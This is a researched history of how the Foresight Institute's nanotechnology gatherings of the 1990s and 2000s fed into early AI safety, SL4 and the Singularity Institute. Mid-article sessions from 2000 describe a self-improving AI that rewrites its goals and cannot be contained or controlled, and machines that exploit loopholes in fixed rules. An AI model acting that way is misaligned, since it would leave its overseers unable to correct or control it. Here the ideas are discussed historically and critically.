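# How people and ideas moved from the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology circle into AI safety

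## What was the Foresight Institute, and who belonged to its circle?

The Foresight Institute is an American non-profit organisation, long based in Palo Alto, California. Christine Peterson and the engineer K. Eric Drexler founded it in 1986 to prepare for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of making products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Nobody has built such machines, but the institute drew a circle of engineers, programmers, investors, lawyers and economists who met to work out what would follow if somebody did. They often discussed artificial intelligence, and some of them later founded, funded or shaped the field of AI safety.

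AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, especially harm their makers didn't intend. A superintelligence would be an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### What Drexler proposed

Drexler explained his idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation*, which appeared in the spring of 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in 1959 that tiny machines might build things atom by atom, and Drexler had published a technical paper in 1981 on how to do this by redesigning proteins. The book begins by explaining that the arrangement of atoms distinguishes sand from computer chips and healthy tissue from diseased tissue. In a later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2023) calls everything from flint tools to silicon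 chips "bulk technology", because the maker moves huge numbers of atoms without controlling any one of them. "Molecular technology" would handle atoms individually. Drexler's evidence that this could work was the living cell, which already uses molecular machines to build things.

The word "nanotechnology" came to have a broader meaning than Drexler's. By 1987 a British trade journal was using it for any manufacture or measurement at scales from 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The United States government later adopted roughly that meaning for its National Nanotechnology Initiative, which mostly funded materials science and very small devices. Drexler's narrower sense is now called "molecular nanotechnology".

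Drexler's proposal centred on the assembler, a molecular machine that could build other structures, including copies of itself. It would press reactive molecules together by physical force, whereas chemists mix them in solution and let them collide. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, reprints Drexler's estimate of its speed, which came from simple scaling. He reasoned that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move about fifty million times as fast, so a million movements a second would be slow. To copy itself, the assembler would need chemicals, energy and instructions. Drexler pictured the instructions as a long molecule with bumps along it, which a reading device would translate into arm movements, much as older computers read punched paper tape. The tape would have to carry the plans for the assembler, the reading device, the other parts and the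 tape itself. He did not think that assemblers could make everything that could exist, a caveat the survey also quotes.

Copying makes the scheme both cheap and frightening. If every machine makes one copy of itself in each round, one machine becomes more than a billion after thirty rounds. In *Engines*, Drexler described what swarms of nearly indestructible artificial microbes might do if they multiplied out of control, which people came to call the "gray goo" problem. The idea did his cause a good deal of damage. According to *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the Foresight Institute's account of its own history, many scientists kept away because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible or pressed for medical miracles they could not see how to build.

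Drexler himself moved away from the swarm and came to favour a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, which would turn purified chemicals into finished products and could not run loose. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper called "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". A news report on it, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), described Drexler as admitting that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, though runaway replicators remain theoretically possible.

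Whether any of this can be built is disputed. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued between 2001 and 2003 that basic physical principles rule out assemblers. Drexler answered him in print, but the two did not reach agreement. Chemists have made artificial molecular machines and won a Nobel Prize for them in 2016. But the Foresight Institute's *1989*, a recent look back at its first conference, still places self-reproducing systems at "the frontier", some forty years after *Engines*.

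The book also explains why a nanotechnology group would have views about AI. Being able to put atoms anywhere is of little use without knowing which arrangements are worth making. Drexler therefore expected machine intelligence to take over much of scientific inquiry and engineering design, and he treated the two technologies as complementary. He left open whether such machines would be conscious.

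### An institute, a research foundation and a company

The Foresight Institute's current website lists its founders as Peterson and Drexler, who were then married. Other histories also list James C. Bennett, now a director of the institute. Many of the first members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlements. Stewart Brand, the editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, wrote to Foresight for its literature and was soon on its board of advisers. He recalled that Drexler thought the hazards of nanotechnology called for "serious anticipatory debate" and that the couple meant the institute to be a first forum for it.

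Much of Foresight's early work was publishing and organising meetings. Its newsletter, *Foresight Update*, reached readers beyond its subscribers. In April 1989, a moderator at Rutgers University reposted all of *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), with permission, to an internet newsgroup on nanotechnology. Smaller meetings took place at MIT in 1987 and in Seattle in early 1989. The first Foresight conference, in Palo Alto in October 1989, brought together invited scientists from fields such as protein design, molecular electronics and the imaging of single atoms. A general conference for entrepreneurs, students and policymakers followed in 1992, and seventeen more technical conferences between 1993 and 2014.

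The institute also awarded the Feynman Prize. The first went in 1993 to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology who had modelled a tool for pulling single hydrogen atoms off a surface. The second went in 1995 to Nadrian Seeman, who built cubes out of DNA. These were respectable choices, and J. Fraser Stoddart, who won in 2007, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2016. Foresight's policy work consisted of briefs, white papers, safety guidelines and a technical roadmap that it produced with the research organisation Battelle in 2007.

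On paper, three organizations divided the work. Foresight handled education and did no laboratory research of its own. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a non-profit foundation formed in 1991, handled research and sponsored the writing of Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Zyvex, one of the first companies in the field, tried to build and sell the technology under James Von Ehr, who had made his career in software.

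The same people appear in all of these organizations. *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), a Foresight Institute press release, lists the computer scientist Ralph Merkle as a Principal Fellow at Zyvex and a member of Foresight's board of advisers. The author's note to Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) lists Drexler as chairman of Foresight and research fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. An endorsement of one of these organizations by another is therefore weak evidence of outside support.

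### Senior Associates and Extropians

Senior Associates were members who pledged to support Foresight for five years. In return they could attend gatherings, where the institute hoped they would find contacts and information for their own technical, academic or commercial projects. The gatherings were small at first. Vetter (1994), in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, counted a little over seventy Senior Associates at a day of talks by Drexler, Merkle and others, with several days of looser discussion before and after. By May 1999 Foresight was advertising a weekend gathering for two hundred people.

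The Foresight Institute opened its technical conferences to reporters, but under its press policy, journalists who wanted to attend the gatherings had to join as Senior Associates and pay the same fee as everyone else. In a later version of the policy, the institute asked attendees not to publish what they heard. These restrictions make it harder to trace ideas. Programmes, session descriptions and some participants' notes survive, but the programmes list people the organisers hoped to see, who may not all have come. Several entries for the May 2000 gathering, including the one for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, are marked "tentative".

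The Extropians were a neighbouring transhumanist movement of the late 1980s to the 2000s that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Members of their email list discussed nanotechnology, AI and cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperature after legal death in the hope of later repair. Foresight's circle shared some of these interests. Drexler had argued in *Engines* that future cell-repair machines gave dying people a reason to have themselves preserved, and Peterson has had arrangements for her own preservation since the mid-1980s. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists sessions on life extension, moving minds into computers and surviving the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future hard to predict.

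An outside account, the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* (2004), describes advocates in Drexler's orbit who "often link nanotechnology with artificial intelligence" and expect people to merge with machines before long. This is good evidence that Foresight's circle and the Extropians shared interests, but poor evidence that they shared members. Neither the academy's description nor Foresight's programme mentions the Extropians by name, and a person could hold all these opinions without belonging to either group.

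### Why write safety rules for a machine that nobody could build?

From the beginning, Foresight aimed both to promote nanotechnology and to study the trouble it might cause. The case for studying that trouble early rested on Drexler's argument that competition will drive firms and armies to push any useful technology towards the limits set by physics. One can therefore be fairly confident about what will eventually exist while having very little idea when it will come or what it will cost. A local ban only moves the work underground or offshore. If all this is right, it makes sense to work out the arguments beforehand, and Drexler wrote in *Engines* that people's chances would be better if "a sound set of ideas has been hammered out" by the time the public takes notice.

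The circle had considered the objection that people can worry about only so much and should focus on dangers they already face. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a 1991 book by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, accepts that people have little energy for long-term problems and that trivial or illusory ones would waste it. The three offered the chapter as a way to identify nanotechnology problems that somebody must solve but might neglect. That is a reasonable aim, but it depends on predicting the technology correctly, and their record at that is mixed.

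The Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology are the best test of the approach. Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. Foresight lists twelve participants: Peterson, Drexler and Bennett, who had been with Foresight since its founding, and Merkle, Neil Jacobstein, Philippe Van Nedervelde, Glenn Reynolds, Pat Parker, Ed Niehaus, Mark Miller, Tanya Jones and Greg Burch. Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, became mainly responsible for maintaining the text. In *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, he told an audience at Stanford some months before the guidelines were published that the technology "has not quite happened yet".

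The participants wanted developers to regulate themselves before a frightened government did it for them. They hoped that organisations funding research would adopt the Guidelines, and that the text might later become specific enough to support enforceable law. Above all, they wanted to prevent artificial replicators from being able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They modelled the Guidelines on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, which privately funded scientists continued to follow voluntarily. The precedent is not an exact match, because those biologists could already run the experiments they were regulating and so knew what they involved.

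The group declined to endorse any treaty. They reasoned that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it, and law-abiding countries would fall behind. This argument has some merit, but it is at least as strong against voluntary guidelines, because a developer who would evade a ban can ignore a guideline more easily. The drafters partly saw this problem and proposed denying the most advanced forms of the technology to those who refused the rules, but they never fully explained who would enforce this.

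For about a year the draft circulated mainly among sympathisers, though Merkle attached it to his testimony to Congress in June 1999. The participants were still debating whether it was fit for wide publication when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy argued for giving up some research into self-replicating technologies, and a much larger public began to hear about these technologies. Robert Freitas, who had written a book on medical nanotechnology, then reviewed the draft critically, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. Foresight invited Joy to a discussion of version 3.6 in May and announced the first public version on 14 June 2000. The timing suggests that Joy's article hastened the publication of the Guidelines, but Foresight's account gives only the order of events.

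Within five years the drafters had to rewrite the Guidelines around a different machine. In the October 2004 version, the Foresight Institute described factory-style equipment whose parts, if removed from the system, would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The first Guidelines had concentrated on free-standing replicators, which Drexler no longer thought anyone needed to build. This could be seen as a failure of early safety work, since it aimed at the wrong design, or as a modest success, since years of analysis turned up a safer design before any factory existed. Both readings seem fair, though the second is less impressive because nobody has built such a factory since.

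### Contact and influence

Borrowing an idea counts as influence when the borrower cites or acknowledges the source, and Joy's part in the Guidelines meets that standard. Foresight records that he took part in the May 2000 discussion, which alone would establish only contact. But it also credits him with proposing that developers be required to carry insurance, and reports that Jacobstein incorporated feedback from the discussion into version 3.7, which includes a provision on insurance discounts for developers who comply.

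Many links between Foresight and AI safety are of the weaker kind. For example, when Foresight opened its blog, Nanodot, in May 2000, the first post announced a new paper on how to build an AI that could rewrite its own source code. The post proves that someone at Foresight knew of the paper and thought it worth announcing, but we would need other evidence to tell whether the paper changed anyone's mind there or whether its author had taken anything from Drexler.

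## What happened at Foresight's gatherings, and who met there?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the paper that opened the blog Nanodot, a few months before he helped found the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that aimed to build a self-improving AI. He also wrote the announcement. In the Foresight Institute's archive of the blog, he says he might revise the paper before "the Foresight Conference", probably the Senior Associates' gathering of 19–21 May 2000, titled "Confronting Singularity". A second gathering followed in September, and the two programmes list many people who later shaped or funded AI safety.

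### The weekends of the 1990s

For most of the 1990s AI was a side topic at these weekends. In October 1994, according to Vetter's notes, Drexler answered sceptics who compared nanotechnology with AI and nuclear fusion, two fields with a history of big promises. He argued that those fields still faced basic scientific questions, such as what intelligence is, while nanotechnology needed only a lot of engineering. He said people counting on the technology should plan on it taking twenty years, and people afraid that a rival would get it first should plan on ten. He called both estimates conservative, which is sensible because the cautious guess depends on which mistake would hurt more. Both dates have long passed, and no one has built an assembler.

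AI came up again later that day as a tool, in a session on computer security. Participants considered testing molecular machines in a simulation before releasing them into the real world. They thought that if AI reached human level, many simulated agents could search for weaknesses in the defences.

The October 1996 gathering was almost all about nanotechnology. According to the Foresight Institute's *1996 Senior Associate Gathering* (1996), attendees were to design molecules on computers and write on their badges the year they expected someone to win the Feynman Grand Prize. Two Senior Associates, Marc Arnold and Jim Von Ehr, had founded the prize at the previous year's gathering, according to a Foresight Institute photo caption. The prize was $250,000, and winning it would require the equivalent of a nanorobot. The closest thing to an AI session was a discussion of whether poor control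 software, which was already limiting robotics, would also limit nanotechnology.

Minsky, who advised Foresight, agreed to speak at the May 1997 gathering. In *Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering*, Peterson (1997) told members that one never knew what he would talk about. Members pledged at least $250 a year and paid another $95 for the weekend.

The programme for May 1998 is better evidence than the 2000 list that Foresight and the Extropians shared members. The Foresight Institute's *Announcements for May 29-31, 1998, Senior Associate Gathering* (1998) introduced Greg Burch as an "extropian" lawyer who would speak on the legal issues of nanotechnology. Nine months later Burch took part in the Monterey workshop that drafted the Foresight Guidelines. So at least one person who belonged to both circles did substantive work in Foresight's.

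By September 1999 the range of subjects was much wider. The Foresight Institute's *Openness in the Realms of "Stuff" and Bits* (1999) invited eighty people. Doug Lenat was to speak about Cyc, his fifteen-year effort to teach a computer the millions of things an ordinary person knows. Drexler had discussed Lenat's earlier program, EURISKO, in *Engines*. Eric Schmidt, who then ran the software company Novell and later ran Google, was scheduled to talk off the record about the future. During a break for "toys", attendees could watch demonstrations of PayPal, a new way to send money electronically. The Foresight Institute's *Program 1999 Fall Foresight Weekend* (1999) marks nearly all of these speakers "CONFIRMED", so it is a better guide to attendance than most of the other programmes.

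In 1999 Foresight also set up a market where attendees could bet on questions such as when someone would win the Grand Prize. Foresight reported that the market at a later gathering included two new claims about how and when AI would appear. The date of the Grand Prize still caused the most argument.

### How "Confronting Singularity" worked

Peterson first advertised the May 2000 weekend for three hundred people. Kittlitz (2000), in *Re: See you there!*, forwarded her invitation to the Extropians' email list, including the names of 1999 attendees such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge. The later announcement, the Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), was for two hundred people. The organisers rejected the view that nobody can usefully predict anything beyond the Singularity, and thought people could still affect how it turned out by changing the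 initial conditions.

The organisers planned few lectures. They borrowed a method called PatchWorks from the consulting firm MG Taylor, in which small groups work on a problem and pass their results to other groups. According to the Foresight Institute's description, each group would get a question or scenario and a suggested form for its answer. If an earlier group had worked on the subject, the new group would first criticise that group's results, then extend them or try something else. A volunteer called the Memetic Engineer (a meme is an idea that spreads between people) would take notes, a team called the Assembler would type them up, and someone called the Brain would decide which later sessions should see them.

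The organisers scheduled more than a hundred groups in at least a dozen parallel tracks and wanted an action plan by Sunday night. Afterwards Foresight asked attendees to send in their notes for the members' website, which is one reason the questions are better known today than the answers.

### Runaway AI, machine ethics and diminishing returns

The Foresight Institute's list of topics for the weekend has about sixty-five headings, and roughly half a dozen concern machine intelligence. Most of the exercise texts are unsigned. When the list has only one name for a session, that person probably wrote the text, but this is a guess.

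Peter Voss, an AI developer, led the session called "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". Participants were to assume that AI with human-level intelligence and self-awareness is possible, and that it would probably arrive in 5 to 30 years (2005 to 2030), by design or by accident. Such an AI could redesign itself much better than people could, so it could raise its own intelligence and rewrite its main goals. Voss found it hard to see how anyone could contain, control or outsmart it. He asked the group whether people could predict or guide its goals.

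Voss thought the best available approach was philosophical and psychological. People might work out what morality a rational mind would arrive at, how its surroundings would affect its view of humans, and whether some deeply embedded emotional structure would end up directing it. This reasoning leaves out that an AI with a goal has a reason to keep it, because a version of itself with other goals would stop pursuing the first one. Even if it can rewrite its goals, it may never want to. Asking what morality a rational mind would arrive at also helps only if rational minds tend to agree about morality, which many philosophers deny.

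Josh Hall, a computer scientist whom the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had hired away from Rutgers, wanted to build morality into intelligent machines. His session was titled "Machine Rights", though its text is mostly about how machines would treat people. He found two existing proposals inadequate. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics put human welfare first, but Asimov came to see that really intelligent robots would reinterpret the laws and find loopholes. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected people to live by taxing the machines that had overtaken them. Hall pointed out that corporations already hire very clever people to get around tax law, and thought it silly to expect hyperintelligent machines to behave differently.

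So Hall asked whether people could make machines that want to do the right thing and understand why it is right. He admitted that this would be hard, since moral philosophers cannot agree on what ethics is, and programmers were struggling badly even with language, which people at least thought they understood. He mentioned a new theory of moral knowledge that might help, but the exercise does not explain it. His objection to fixed rules is stronger than his alternative. A rule offers little protection if a clever machine can reinterpret it, but a machine's idea of "right" can also go wrong, and its makers would then have no rule to fall back on.

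For a session on robotics, the organisers paired Minsky with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as Memetic Engineer. The exercise started with hardware. Moravec had put the brain's processing power at about 10^14 operations a second, and others had estimated 10^17 or more. Nanotechnology would allow computers well beyond either figure, and better ways to scan a working brain, so that programmers could try to copy the methods of the human cortex. The next question, and the one that mattered most for AI safety, was whether an AI that improved itself would accelerate to superintelligence or meet diminishing returns and progress slowly.

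Each improvement makes the AI a better designer, which speeds up the next improvement, but the easy improvements tend to come first, so later ones are harder to find. Progress accelerates if the AI's skill grows faster than this difficulty, and slows down otherwise. Acceleration was a premise of Voss's exercise, while the robotics exercise left the question open. The latter was more defensible in 2000, because nobody had a system on which to measure skill or difficulty.

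Another session, "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em", dealt with uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. It came from people who would have liked uploading to work, but the exercise text argues against the idea. Uploading looked so complex that it would probably need superhuman intelligence, so AI would come first. People who used AI to enhance their own thinking would still fall behind AI systems not tied to a human brain. If joining the machines was unlikely to work, it became more important to find out whether they would be benign or obedient, which is a fairly direct case for studying the goals of AI systems.

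### Markets, contracts and money

Several people who matter later in this history were scheduled for sessions on other subjects. The economist Robin Hanson had one called "Singularity Economics", on whether growth might speed up dramatically in the next half century, and another on idea futures, which are bets on disputed questions whose odds can serve as a running estimate of what informed people believe. Nick Szabo's session, "Smart Contracts", was about building contract terms into hardware and software so that breaking the contract becomes expensive. Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal and later a donor to AI safety, was to lead a discussion of private electronic currency and how to keep governments from panicking about it.

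Merkle had a session on making self-copying machines safe by design. One method was the "broadcast architecture", in which the machines carry no complete plans and wait for instructions from outside. He thought such measures could effectively eliminate accidental runaway replication, but they would not stop someone from building a weapon on purpose. He wanted countermeasures against such weapons ready in advance, and he suggested that some of the analysis should perhaps stay private.

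### Who turned up in May

Brian Atkins, who helped found the Singularity Institute that year, went to the May weekend and described it to the Extropians' list five days after it ended. In *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, Atkins (2000) reported that several people had failed to appear, including Minsky and Kurzweil. The organisers had scheduled Minsky for three sessions, on war, robotics and uploading. Atkins's report is consistent with a Foresight Institute notice from July 2000 that lists both men among the speakers and participants at "previous events in this series", since Peterson had counted Kurzweil among the 1999 group and Minsky had been on the programme in 1997.

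Atkins thought the weekend was great for meeting people and finding money, but he found the discussions noisy and chaotic. Most participants struck him as less well informed than he was and surprisingly conservative, with a vision of the future not much bolder than *Star Trek*. Very few wanted to speed up the Singularity. He was also disappointed that Foresight seemed to be staying with nanotechnology and neglecting other routes to the Singularity.

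Atkins was one of perhaps two hundred attendees, and he judged the others partly by whether they shared his aims. But the organisers' own words support him on Foresight's priorities. Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, reposted the April invitation, which lists eight matters the weekend was meant to influence. They include who gets nanotechnology first, who owns the resources of space and whether anyone can prevent nanotechnological war. None is about keeping AI under control, though the question of which entities will have "human rights" could cover machines.

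Eugene Leitl (2000), replying to Atkins under the same heading, wanted Foresight to change course for a different reason. He thought that the mainstream had accepted nanotechnology, so Foresight should live up to its name and move into risk analysis and countermeasures. He also complained about the price of the weekend, which he put at over $600. The Foresight Institute's registration page lists fees of $395 to $595, depending on how early people booked, plus membership for those who had not yet joined. Fees of this size favoured people with money or an employer who would pay, which fits Atkins's praise for the weekend as a place to find funding.

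### Thiel and Yudkowsky on one afternoon

The Foresight Institute (2000) expected 150 people at the Hotel Crowne Plaza Cabana in Palo Alto on 8–10 September. This time there were lectures, each with twenty minutes for the talk and ten for questions, followed by fifteen minutes for people to chat with the speaker. Vinge, whom the organisers credited with coining the term "Singularity", opened the Sunday programme. The afternoon programme below is from the Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000).

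| Time | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1:30 | Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal | Freeing money and transactions, above all in the developing world |
| 2:15 | Jim McCoy, founder of Autonomous Zone Industries | Mojo Nation, software for private file trading |
| 3:00 | John Smart, SingularityWatch | Why people should take the Singularity seriously |
| 3:45 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute | How to get machine intelligence sooner |
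| 4:30 | Marvin Minsky ("PROBABLE") | The state of AI |

The timetable suggests a possible early link between Yudkowsky and Thiel, who later became a major donor to the Singularity Institute. Foresight scheduled them on the same stage about two hours apart, but the programme was "subject to many changes", and it doesn't show that Thiel stayed for Yudkowsky's talk or that they spoke. Thiel's subject had nothing to do with AI, and PayPal's connection with the gatherings went back at least to the demonstrations of 1999, so he had reasons to come that did not involve Yudkowsky.

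In 2000 the Singularity Institute's founders were the ones at the gathering who wanted to hasten the Singularity, although Yudkowsky later became known for warning against building superintelligence. The organisers wrote that he "has a plan for making it happen sooner", because in his view people needed machine intelligence immediately. They wrote in a breezy style and may have simplified, but the description was probably fair, since his colleague Atkins had complained in May that too few people wanted to speed up the Singularity.

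The September programme also suggests that Foresight was less exclusively committed to nanotechnology than Atkins had feared. Three of the last four lectures on Sunday were about the Singularity or AI. The organisers still gave Saturday morning to Drexler and Von Ehr, with the computer security expert Peter Neumann speaking between them.

### The cryonics link

Cryonics gave some of this circle a personal reason to care about the distant future. During freezing, ice crystals tear cells, the remaining fluid becomes too salty, and large organs can crack. Cells also start to break down once the blood stops flowing, and a cryonics patient is legally dead before the cooling starts. Surgeons couldn't repair billions of damaged cells one at a time, and most drugs help only tissue that can still respond to them. The cell-repair machines in *Engines* seemed to get around both obstacles because they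 would be small enough to work inside the tissue and would do the repairs themselves. But they could restore only what could be inferred from the remains. If freezing or death had destroyed the structures that hold memory and personality, even a perfect repair machine could restore a healthy body but not the original person.

Vetter noted that at the 1994 gathering, Drexler described diamond window panes as really simple to design and cell-repair machines as very much harder. One possible method was to let "artificial evolution" find the design, which Drexler thought people would have to approach very carefully. In his exercise on complex systems at the May 2000 weekend, Hall explained that evolution needs only a test for success, so it can produce a machine that its makers don't understand. People might then be unable to check the systems they most needed to trust, among which he included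 cell-repair machines and "replacement bodies and minds". Engineers now have a similar worry about AI systems, because they train them rather than design them part by part.

Cryonics was a small part of the programmes. In May 1998 Jim Halperin was to speak about *The First Immortal*, his novel about cryonics and nanotechnology. The description of the May 2000 life-extension exercise includes "effective cryonics preparations" among practical steps, along with diet, exercise and investment knowledge. Voss was listed for both that session and the one on runaway AI. The programmes of 1998 and 2000 do not list any speaker as holding a post at Alcor, the best-known cryonics organisation, or at a rival.

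An interest in cryonics could make people either more cautious about AI or more eager to hurry it. Anyone who hopes to wake up in a century needs civilisation to last that long, and so has a reason to be careful with dangerous technology. But the life-extension session was called "Let's not be the last generation to die", and someone who feels that way has a reason to want faster progress.

### From gatherings to Vision Weekends

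Bostrom was on the programme again for the gathering of 20–22 April 2001. He gave a general talk on existential risk, covering human extinction and other ways the future could go permanently wrong. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he later founded, records the talk's title in *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015). Less than a year earlier, Foresight had held a weekend with eight aims, none of which concerned AI control.

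In April 2002 Kurzweil debated Gregory Stock, who studied the future of human genetic engineering, on whether biology or machines would do more to change people. Foresight also loosened its rules on secrecy, releasing files of the presentations for the first time, according to the Foresight Institute's *Senior Associates at Work and/or Play*. The Foresight Institute's *Coverage of Foresight Gathering focuses on Kurzweil-Stock debate* (2002) records that Dan Gillmor, a newspaper columnist and Senior Associate, wrote about the talks. He reported Drexler's opinion that nanotechnologists needed to explain the potential benefits better.

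The gathering had its present name by 2003. KurzweilAI (2003) advertised the "Foresight Vision Weekend" of 2–4 May, with speakers including Drexler, Merkle, Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing. Nanotechnology was still the main subject, and one of the questions for the weekend was how to respond to calls for a moratorium on it.

Vision Weekends have since become larger public events, without the five-year pledge. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Europe 2024* (2024) calls them "annual festivals" and advertises talks, costumes and secret dance parties, with the European event in a palace at Bückeburg, Germany. People from AI companies and AI safety now attend alongside biologists and neuroscientists. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend United Kingdom 2026* (2026) lists staff of Google DeepMind and of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to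 work on risks from AI. Ordinary tickets sold out, and a pass that included the VIP gatherings cost £1,900. The Foresight Institute has scheduled the next American weekend for 13–15 November 2026 in San Francisco.

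## How did SL4 and the Singularity Institute grow out of these meetings?

Yudkowsky started the SL4 mailing list in February 2000, three months before the "Confronting Singularity" weekend. It was an offshoot of the Extropians' email list and did not come out of any Foresight meeting. The meetings had more influence on the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky rushed out a paper for one of them, and when the institute became a tax-exempt charity, he announced this to Foresight's readers and invited them to a session at another meeting.

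### From the Extropians to SL4

SL4 had a smaller predecessor. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians on 5 April that he was opening a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. He vetted every subscriber and asked people he did not know to send something like a draft of their first post or a reason he should want them. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the list's page, where Yudkowsky wrote that members would pool their time, brains, influence and money to reach the Singularity. The page gives the launch date as Sunday, 11 March 1999, but that day was a Thursday. His announcement gave 11 April, a Sunday, which is almost certainly right.

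On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to this list, the Extropians' list and a third transhumanist list. The first SL4 email followed on 6 February. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was active on SL4 and later directed research at the Singularity Institute, called SL4 "an extremist offshoot" of the Extropians' list in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He remembers that one camp of Extropians expected people to stay in charge after some upgrades, such as a higher IQ, an end to ageing and perhaps the ability to fly, while about a tenth of the list, including Yudkowsky and himself, thought human intelligence was nowhere near the limit that physics allows. SL4 was for people who could accept that a human might be to a superintelligence roughly what an amoeba is to a human.

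Goertzel argues that evolution doesn't build the best possible version of anything. A cheetah is fast, but nobody thinks it runs as fast as physics permits, and he sees no reason why the human brain should be an exception. This is a good argument that minds well above the human level are possible, but it doesn't show how soon anyone could build one or what such a mind would want. The Singularity Institute's plans depended on the answers to both questions.

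SL4 branched off from the Extropians' list, where nanotechnologists were part of the conversation. Goertzel remembers Merkle talking there about medical nanorobots. The two lists stayed on good terms, and in February 2002 SL4 held its first live chat on a server lent by the Extropy Institute, according to Yudkowsky's *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002). Yudkowsky warned newcomers that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and that its members preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again.

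Some early messages fell short of that standard. In April 2000 a subscriber named Greg A replied to a thread about a newspaper article by recommending his own company's technology. He hoped it would extend humanity's control of the universe without diluting "our essential humanity".

### Future shock levels

The list takes its name from Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock levels", which ranks people by how futuristic an idea they can accept calmly. People at level 0 are comfortable with everyday technology, and people at level 1 with what technology magazines write about, such as virtual reality. Level 2 includes medical immortality and travel between planets. Level 3 includes molecular nanotechnology, Foresight's main subject, along with uploading and AI of about human ability. Level 4, or SL4, covers Yudkowsky's own main subject, the Singularity and minds vastly greater than human ones.

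Foresight did not seem to mind, and its blog post *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* recommended the scale to readers as a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate spreading of ideas. Readers could tell they had picked the right level if the lower ones bored them and the higher ones sounded flaky. The blog's editors added that they were not endorsing any level as correct, and suggested that better wording could make level 4 ideas easier for newcomers to accept.

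The editors were right to add the caveat, because a person can be calm about something that will never happen. Users of the scale can also flatter themselves, since anyone who doubts the Singularity appears to be merely stuck on a lower level.

Yudkowsky later complained to the Extropians that nearly everyone was misusing his shock level scale. He had meant it to measure what no longer shocked people, but they were using it to describe what they found fascinating. He put New Age believers at about level −3, because pyramids could still impress them. But he wrote that he generally let the audience decide what his terms meant, so he should probably revise the document eventually.

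### A paper, a gathering and an institute

Yudkowsky published version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" on 18 May 2000, the day before "Confronting Singularity" began. He described this version as "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering" in its version history, which Timelines quotes.

Ten weeks later, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the Singularity Institute. Some accounts date this to 22 July, but 27 July 2000 is preferable because it is the incorporation date in the institute's own description of itself. The institute was a Georgia corporation and stayed in the Atlanta area until February 2005, when it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. Until then, Foresight's weekends were one way for the very small charity to reach people in California with money and technical skill.

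Yudkowsky seems to have used the gatherings as deadlines. He published version 2.2.0 of the paper on 7 September 2000, the day before the autumn gathering, where he was due to speak. He released a draft of his next long work on 18 April 2001, two days before the spring gathering. He explained the timing only for the first of these papers, and the other dates could be coincidence, but three in a row make that less likely.

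The Singularity Institute announced its tax-exempt status on 8 April 2001, and Foresight's blog carried the news in the week of the gathering. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* attributes the notice to "Senior Associate Eliezer Yudkowsky", so he had joined Foresight by then. He wrote that donations were now tax-deductible and ended by reminding readers to attend the "Singularity SIG" (special interest group) that weekend. He also described the institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program that understands its own workings well enough to improve itself repeatedly.

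This was a plan to hasten superintelligence, partly because of the danger from nanotechnology. In "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he first wrote in 1996, Yudkowsky hoped that superintelligence would arrive before nanotechnology, because he thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse nanotechnology and might destroy the planet with it.

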